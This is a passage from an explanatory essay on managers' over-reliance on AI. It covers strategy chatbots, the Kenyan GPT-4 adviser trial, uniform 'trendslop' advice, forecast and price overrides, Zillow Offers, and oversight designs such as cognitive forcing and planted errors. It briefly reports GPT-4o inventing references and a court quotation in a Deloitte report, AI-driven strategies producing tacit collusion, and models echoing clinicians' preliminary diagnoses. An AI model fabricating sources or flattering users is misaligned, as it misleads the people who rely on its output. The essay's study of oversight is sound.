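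Managers who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more hopeful about plans that the experts thought had improved a good deal. Aristotle also made managers more hopeful, even though their plans had not improved on average. Managers with PhDs gained the most confidence from Aristotle, and 64% of them asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who had the ordinary chatbot. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that highly educated people may have found Aristotle's causal language familiar and accepted it without much scrutiny.

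Experienced managers were the exception, as Aristotle raised the quality of their plans by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. They also asked it more often to evaluate or refine their ideas. Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a system has to fit both the user and the problem, and say that experienced managers gained quality without inflated confidence. That claim is too strong, because these managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, more than the average for Aristotle users, though the rise may have been justified since their plans improved.

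These subgroup results should be replicated before a company buys software because of them. The 184 experienced managers were split across three conditions, and a few different ratings could have erased the gain in quality. The researchers also deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using three of its ten agents on a fairly simple problem. Both AI groups scored higher afterwards on an automation bias questionnaire, but it measured attitudes, so it can't show whether managers followed more bad advice.

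Considering more factors doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) studied 348 people who had to evaluate strategic options quickly. Those who used a language model considered more factors but in less depth, and felt more overloaded with information, but their predictions did not improve. They also felt less ownership of their decisions, which could matter if the company later needs them to defend the strategy or notice that it is failing.

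The best evidence on actual business results comes from a trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a working paper first released in 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

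According to a revised version of the paper, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A chatbot might tell a café owner to cut prices, advertise more and add new dishes. An owner who knows her margins can see that she can't afford the price cut, while an owner who doesn't know them may try it first. This looks like over-reliance, but it may not meet the strict definition, because the struggling owners might not have recognised bad advice even if they had thought harder.

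The Kenyan result seems to contradict the accelerator study, in which AI helped the weakest plans most. Evaluators in that study scored the written plans, and AI easily improves a weak text. The Kenyan owners had to choose which suggestions to follow, and their choices affected their businesses. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better adviser might give fewer harmful suggestions, but the owner would still decide which ones to try.

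### Whether every company gets the same advice

If language models give everyone similar advice, companies could lose what distinguishes them from their rivals. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies, such as offering something distinctive or competing on low cost. They varied the wording of the question and the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that they ran 15,000 simulations.

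In the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the models kept picking the same side on most of the seven choices. They preferred distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. They clearly disagreed only on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Better prompts and more detail about the company made little difference. When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both strategies at once, which can leave a company with no clear priority.

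Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training texts, in which words like "differentiation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" does not. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) similarly traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. A discount airline might get advice from such a model to build a distinctive brand, even though its business depends on low costs.

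The test measured only how consistent the advice was, so it doesn't show whether the advice was bad. Some choices may have the same best answer for most companies, and human consultants follow fashions too. A company that can't pay next month's wages shouldn't prioritize the long term. But counting errors would have required cases with an agreed right answer, and strategy has no such cases.

A model's decisions also don't always match its stated preferences. The seven models favoured the long term, and ChatGPT leaned towards exploring new opportunities. In the battery simulation, GPT-5 protected the established business and stopped investing in the new one. The tasks were different, but a leader who wants to know how a model would divide a budget should test it on that task instead of asking about its general approach to strategy.

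Some evidence suggests that using similar models doesn't necessarily lead people to similar decisions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot and then wrote advice. Their advice echoed their own chatbot's words, but it was not noticeably more similar among people who had used the same company's model, whose conversations had developed differently. The study measured the wording and meaning of texts about dilemmas, so it doesn't rule out the similarity Romasanta and colleagues found. Two companies could, for example, receive reports with different examples, figures and slogans that both recommend moving upmarket.

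Similar strategies can also be profitable, at customers' expense. Neshenko and Ryall, in the *Strategy Science* issue, show that AI-driven strategies can lead to tacit collusion, in which rivals stop competing hard without agreeing to do so. People could restart innovation but may prefer the profits. Directors would not conclude from those profits that the company relied too much on its AI.

Nobody has yet measured whether real competitors' strategies have grown more alike because of AI. Researchers could start by giving managers of several imaginary rivals different information, letting some of them consult the same model, and comparing how often managers with and without the model choose the same market.

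### Invented references in a Deloitte report

Leaders who never use a chatbot may still receive its output from their advisers. In late 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the professional services firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025, after it had gone through Deloitte's checks.

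Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It accepted that some references were wrong but did not say publicly that AI had invented them.

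As with the West Ham match, anyone who looked for the book or opened the judgment could easily have found the errors. Deloitte has not explained who checked the references, so it is unclear whether its reviewers trusted the AI, trusted the colleague who had used it or never looked at the footnotes. Reviewers with little time may reasonably concentrate on a report's findings, but references are much quicker to check than a strategic judgement. A client who finds one invented source also has good reason to question the parts of the report that nobody can look up.

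The department said that the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations. The findings may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's own examination of the system. But in places the new version had replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

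## When managers override forecasts and prices

Companies can check sales forecasts much sooner than strategic advice. If a company keeps both the software's forecast and the manager's revision, it can see which was closer to actual sales. Some companies have also ignored a random share of their managers' overrides to see how doing so affected profits.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Forecasting software usually predicts demand from past sales. Planners then adjust the figure, often in a meeting with sales and marketing staff, to allow for things missing from the software's data, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. At three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it, while small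 ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

Those three companies were manufacturers, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the errors before and after:

| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
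|---|---|---|
| Average error of the software's forecast | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error of the software's forecast | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Share of adjustments in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |

The median error fell even for upward adjustments, so a minority of overly optimistic ones must have caused most of the loss of accuracy. Percentage errors also make optimism look worse than pessimism. A forecast of 100 units when 50 sell is 100% out, while a forecast of 50 when 100 sell is only 50% out. The measure in the last row doesn't have this problem, and it shows a much smaller gap.

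Small upward adjustments went in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for large ones. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that a large change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have a good reason. They suspect that planners make many small changes just to show they are doing their job. They attribute the errors in upward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

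Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments would have increased the average gain in accuracy from 3.6 percentage points to over 20. The second figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Across all the forecasts they adjusted, the average gain would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

The fourth company, a retailer, appeared to do much worse, with upward adjustments doubling the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so their figures were meant to be higher than likely sales. Scoring them as sales forecasts would make some sensible decisions look like mistakes. The retailer couldn't tell which decisions were sensible because it had never checked whether it was holding too much stock or too little.

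Later evidence is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. They found little sign that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

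### Two experiments with car parts

Because a more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money, an American car-parts retailer tested how its buyers' overrides affected profit. Its software flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, and the buyers rejected more than half these recommendations. For a year, the retailer ignored the overrides in a random selection of stores and followed them in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

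Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had little sales history for these parts because car owners get replacements from the dealer while their cars are under warranty. But the same manufacturers supply both the dealers and the retailer, so the retailer's buyers could ask them which parts were selling. The overall effect of overrides was negative because most of the products were mature or in decline.

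A later experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to decide what to stock. Profits were 4.92% higher than with the algorithm alone.

The benefit was again concentrated in a small share of the products. The 24 merchants dealt with 17,476 products, and the tenth with the highest gross margins produced about two-thirds of the net gain. For some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for nearly as large a share of the low-margin ones (79%) as of the high-margin ones (82%). Kesavan and colleagues also found that merchants greatly improved the forecasts for new products but barely changed the average accuracy for established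 ones.

The different averages may reflect what the merchants could change. In the 2020 experiment, a merchant who had heard that a part was selling well could only keep it on the shelf or let it be removed. In the later one, a merchant could raise the forecast by 10% and let the algorithm choose which stores should stock the part. But the experiments also covered different products and decisions, and neither directly compared the two kinds of override.

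### Overriding prices at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando lets an algorithm set most of its discounts, but category managers can override it. They can only lower a price, and they must give a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary the discount by country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides at random.

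The first experiment covered 32,000 products whose overrides the company already expected to do badly, after comparing the profit margins it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides increased profits. In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products, blocking every override reduced revenue without significantly changing profit. Overrides that the company expected to do well did increase profits.

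A company could therefore block only the overrides it expects to do worst. But its prediction of which ones those are may rely on the same demand forecast as the algorithm's price. If that forecast misses a sudden fashion for wide trousers, a manager's price that allows for the trend may look like a mistake.

Average profits are also a poor measure of how well overrides protect a company from rare disasters. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that unsupervised software priced at $23 million. They also mention thousands of products that software priced at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

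### What a good override depends on

An override can improve on a forecast only if the manager knows something that the software doesn't, or can correct a consistent error in it. Kesavan and colleagues give a condition for how much the manager has to know. Let $e$ be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let $a$ be the manager's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is $e + a$, and its variance is

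$$\mathrm{Var}(e+a) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(a) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,a).$$

Adjusting adds $\mathrm{Var}(a)$, so it makes the errors less variable only if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e,a) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(a).$$

A manager's adjustments improve forecasts only if they lower those that are too high and raise those that are too low often enough to outweigh the noise they add. If the adjustments vary as much as the software's errors, the correlation between the two must be below −0.5. A manager can therefore have useful information and still make the forecast worse. In the 2025 experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,769.

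If adjustments vary half as much as the errors, a correlation more negative than −0.25 is enough to make them worthwhile. Small adjustments need less information to be worthwhile, so the harm they did in the 2009 study suggests that planners based them on very little information.

Sometimes an algorithm lacks a simple fact, such as that a shipment has been lost. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering algorithm kept counting lost shipments as stock in transit, so it ordered too little. People could spot the loss and order more, even when a language model reviewing the same recommendation had missed it.

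People often fail to recognise when they know more than an algorithm and when they don't. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, participants tended to mix their own prediction and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information and not closely enough when they had none. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

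Managers also need a reason to act in the company's interest. According to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, grocery managers override AI orders to avoid empty shelves. Suppose a manager orders 120 lettuces when the software recommends 100. If customers buy 95, the company pays for the waste, but if they want 115, the manager avoids complaints. Under the override rule, a manager who bears more of the consequences of running out than of over-ordering will reject good advice more often than is best for the company, even if their trust in the software is perfectly calibrated.

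Feedback on past overrides is hard to get. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. An override can also hide what would have happened without it. If a manager cuts a coat's price from €100 to €70 and it sells out, nobody learns whether it would have sold at €90. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that overrides also change the sales data from which the algorithm learns. Ignoring a random share of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, gives managers and developers a fair comparison of results with and without them.

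Showing people the results of their decisions may not change their behaviour. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making unnecessary adjustments even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But feedback did help in a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, also in the special issue. Of the managers who learned how well they had chosen workers, 50% left the choice to an algorithm, compared with 34% of the others.

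### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Frequent overrides can look like algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Participants in their experiments predicted outcomes such as how well students would do in a business degree, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster, because they had also seen it make mistakes.

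*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much. Participants who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it. Suppose a model is wrong by 10 points on average and a person by 20. If the person can change each of the model's forecasts by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 12, which is still far below the person's 20.

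*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) supports this finding with a laboratory experiment in which people were more willing to hand pricing over to an algorithm when they could override it. Customers may also want a human in charge. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a human adviser the final say neither improved nor lowered the quality of the AI's investment advice, but it made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially when it involved more risk.

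Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make judgments such as estimating a person's weight from a photograph and predicting which songs would be popular. Participants changed their answers more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate.

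The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants generally received advice without seeing how it turned out. Managers who review a forecast every week see its mistakes and have opinions of their own, so their situation is closer to the one that produces aversion than that of a person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar market, which is closer to the one that produces appreciation.

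Demand planners seem to be less forgiving of AI than of older software. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. After errors, planners made larger corrections if the system was labelled as AI, even when both systems performed equally well. But they adjusted forecasts less as the system improved, so their reaction wasn't a fixed dislike of algorithms.

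The car-parts buyers' high override rate doesn't prove that they were averse to algorithms either. Their overrides helped with new products, where they could get information the software didn't have.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, a business run by the American property website Zillow, used software to buy homes directly from their owners, then repaired and resold them. In early 2021, Zillow began to treat the Zestimate, its published computer estimate of a home's value, as an initial cash offer for some homes. Eight months later, it announced that it was closing the business. According to *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter and planned to cut 2,000 jobs, 25% of its staff.

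Zillow said the Zestimate's median error for homes on the market was about 2%. That is $8,000 on a $400,000 home, and half of the errors were larger. To make a profit, the company also had to predict what the home would sell for months later and subtract the cost of repairs, interest and fees.

A company that buys homes at prices set by a model can lose money even if the model is right on average, because owners know things about their homes that the model doesn't capture. Suppose the model values half of all homes 5% too high and half 5% too low. If 80% of owners offered too much accept, but only 20% of those offered too little do, the company will overpay for four in five of the homes it buys. On average, it will pay 3% too much, or $12,000 on a $400,000 home.

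Zillow had employed more than 100 pricing analysts to catch such errors by comparing the algorithm's figures with the prices of similar homes, as Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* Former employees told reporters that the company, wanting to buy homes faster, later restricted the analysts' power to change those figures. Nobody has published how many offers the analysts would have lowered or how often they would have been right.

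Zillow was trying to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor, through an initiative that staff called Project Ketchup. An employee quoted by Inman (2021) said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50–60%. The executives should have realized from such a high acceptance rate that the offers were too generous.

In a court document published by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026), however, shareholders who sued Zillow allege that executives thought the algorithm's prices were too low to meet the company's purchase targets. They allege that the executives therefore added "overlays" that raised Zillow's offers, and that the company overpaid significantly. If this is true, Zillow lost some money by overriding the algorithm upward, the same direction as the sales planners' most harmful adjustments.

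Other evidence supports the claim that Zillow overpaid, but not any one explanation for it. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 Zillow homes. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied that the homes had risen in value by 27% a year since they were last sold, while local prices had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. This comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because some of the homes may have been renovated since their last sale and prices had recently risen unusually fast. In October, Zillow stopped making new offers and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. BloombergQuint reports another analysis, in which two-thirds of Zillow's listings had asking prices below what it had paid, by 4.5% on average.

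Zillow's chief executive said the company closed its home-buying business because it couldn't forecast home prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). That is plausible, since the pandemic had made the market unusual, but unpredictable prices were a reason to make lower offers and buy fewer homes until the first ones had sold. Zillow instead raised its offers and bought more homes, so its growth targets must also have contributed to the closure.

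The case that Zillow relied too much on its software depends mainly on whether analysts could see that offers were too high and executives made them defer to the software. But if executives also raised the software's prices, as the shareholders allege, they distrusted it when its prices limited growth. Zillow may have stopped people who knew the local market from overriding the software while letting others who wanted more purchases override it.

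Zillow's records could show how much each of these mistakes cost. Someone would have to compare each home's resale price with the algorithm's original figure, the price after any overlay and any lower price an analyst had proposed. If Zillow would have made a profit by paying the original figures, the overlays caused the loss. If those figures were also too high, the algorithm was at fault, and the analysts' proposals would show whether anyone could have known about the error.

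## Which oversight designs reduce over-reliance

Zillow's analysts could correct the algorithm only while they were allowed to change its prices. Reviewers also have to notice which outputs are wrong, and designers have tried to help them by changing what they see, when they see it and what they must do before accepting an output.

### Recording a judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they accept advice on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions online with 199 adults in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. One forcing version made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button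 to reveal it. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think harder removed only part of the harm, since participants without AI did far better on the pictures that the AI got wrong. It also led people to reject some good advice along with the bad, which the overall score does not show. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other pictures fell from about 72% to about 67%.

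Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a service lets staff choose the version they prefer, they may therefore choose the one that misleads them.

Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of mistake can occur. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, only the staff's first judgement was right in 20 cases, and only the advice was right in 160. Suppose forcing halves over-reliance, from 50% to 25%, but raises under-reliance from 25% to 30%. Staff then avoid five errors but make eight new ones, so forcing is worthwhile only if following wrong advice is more than 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

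### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of forcing in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The 48 participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

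The researchers edited the advice so that it got worse over time. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, another clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

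Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first, they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than their own unaided first answers, so they would have done better without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

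Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the advice, did not improve accuracy. In the final block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. All the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the groups followed wrong advice in 48% and 35% of cases respectively. The gap changed significantly over the four blocks, but the final block alone is weak evidence of harm. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 27 points against it.

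Deferring to the AI was reasonable at the start. A physician who is right 75% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect it to be right in about 89% of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. The number of disagreements should make her suspicious. She would expect to disagree with the AI on about three in ten recordings, but would disagree on about five in ten in the third block and seven or eight in ten in the last.

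Participants who answered first could have noticed this increase, but they seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the trial, although those answers remained about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. They recommend that hospitals and developers monitor results across many cases, since a physician treating patients under time pressure would struggle to spot a gradual failure. Software that already records first judgements could also warn a supervisor when disagreements double.

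### Why forcing helped in one study and failed in the other

The meal and heart-sound studies differ in several ways, and neither tested which difference mattered.

The AI's mistakes were easier to see in the meal study than in the heart-sound study. The meal AI missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had already noticed the rice, for example, could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", so a participant who disagreed could only replay the same ambiguous recording.

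Confidence may also explain part of the difference, because recording an answer first does little to prevent over-reliance if the person doubts that answer. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The experiment had only 27 participants, but the result fits the heart-sound trial, in which nearly half the participants had no professional experience.

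Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results for three kinds of cognitive forcing. They found no significant differences between the three, but the pooled result doesn't show that recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice works by itself.

People may also skip the step. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 American physicians, six did not fully follow the instructions, all of them in the group that had to diagnose the patient before consulting the AI. One of their shortcuts was to paste in the case description without their own diagnosis. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can steer a language model towards the same mistake, so this shortcut may have made the AI's opinion more independent. Software should therefore record the person's answer and keep it from the model.

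### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, cognitive forcing and second opinions had positive effects, while explanations based on similar examples or on the features of a case had none.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations can fail to reduce over-reliance because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and reading an explanation is often as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance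 also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when right answers earned more money.

By the earlier rule for when to check, a good explanation makes the check easier or more likely to expose an error. A fluent paragraph about why a market will grow doesn't help in either way, but a fire forecast that shows the wind speed it is based on helps in both, because a commander can compare that number with the wind at the scene.

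More detail can also make people agree with an AI more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four displays of the same AI advice, from a bare recommendation to one with explanations and a separate verdict for each type of data. The share of good decisions about when to rely on the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed it more often. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have scored higher by always agreeing with it than they did with any of the displays. When people overrode the AI, its advice was correct more than two-thirds of the time.

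Breaking a decision into small checks seems more promising. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for a court ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked each legal requirement separately with AI advice. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting some wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also supports this approach. Seeing the model's answers clearly helped people only when the model was right, but that imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

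### Displayed confidence and sources

A system's confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases people should judge than as a number to show them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Its confidence was low on 280 sentences, and it got only 60.5% of those right, while a majority vote of people got 71.3%. Giving people those 280 and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

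The researchers then gave people ten different forms of AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict raised the total to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to over-rely on the AI. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

Citing sources reduces over-reliance only if readers check them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A briefing should therefore put the relevant sentence from the source next to each important claim, so that readers can compare the two without searching a long document.

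### Reasons, second reviewers and structured challenge

When an organisation makes staff give reasons every time they override an AI system but not when they accept its output, it encourages them to accept. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such rules turn the system's output into the default, and that people gradually become less willing to challenge it. Requiring reasons for both would remove that imbalance.

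The closest experimental evidence is Skitka's 2000 study of accountability, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. People made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for a separate tracking task. A dispatcher who has to explain only her departures from the software has a reason to follow it. Making her answer for whether patients got the right help would give her a reason to check it.

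If staff accept 950 recommendations and spend 20 seconds explaining why they accepted each one, the explanations take more than five hours. If the software picks a random one in 20 for them to explain, the explanations take about 16 minutes, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will pick.

A second reviewer helps most if they haven't seen the AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Two senior radiologists who see the same wrong suggestion may easily make the same mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

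An AI used as a second reviewer may rely too much on the first system's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from another program. False assurances that the code was safe lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did no significant harm, because the models tended to check them. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each of the program's claims in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, though another model gained less.

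Structured challenge suits decisions that allow at least a few minutes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental workload. Doing both was no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions helped more, so their impressions again did not match the results.

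### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two other kinds of deliberate friction. A *reflection machine* gives the user questions about the system's advice, such as what else could explain a patient's symptoms or which facts the system may have overlooked. A *defeater* gives a specific reason to doubt the advice. If a medical system recommends a diagnosis based on a scan, for example, a defeater might show laboratory results that fit a different disease, or a warning that the scan quality is poor.

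They understate the risk that reflection machines will themselves create automation bias. They argue that the risk is small because the machines ask questions instead of stating facts, but a question about the patient's heart draws attention away from the lungs, and a clinician who has answered every question may feel that she has checked everything.

Defeaters address a weakness that the heart-sound trial exposed. The mismatched sound and picture were evidence of a fault, but participants had to notice the mismatch and work out what it meant. A message saying "the sound and the image come from different recordings" would have made the fault much easier to recognise.

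Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection is impractical when people have only seconds, that too many warnings would overload them, and that people can end up answering compulsory questions without thinking. They suggest varying the follow-up questions to keep people engaged. Asking fewer questions would also help, since a warning that appears for one recommendation in 50 is easier to take seriously than one that always appears.

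### Training with failures

Warnings in training are a weak defence against over-reliance. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice, so that clinicians practise catching errors, but this approach still needs a trial.

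Planted errors can also measure whether oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an AI's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes the same test for executives who claim that human review controls their AI risks. The test also gives people more reason to check when they know there are errors to find.

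A few planted errors are not enough to measure reliably how well one person catches mistakes. Someone who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so a manager should judge the team's combined results first. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate employees. Nobody should plant an error in a live emergency.

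### Losing the skill to oversee

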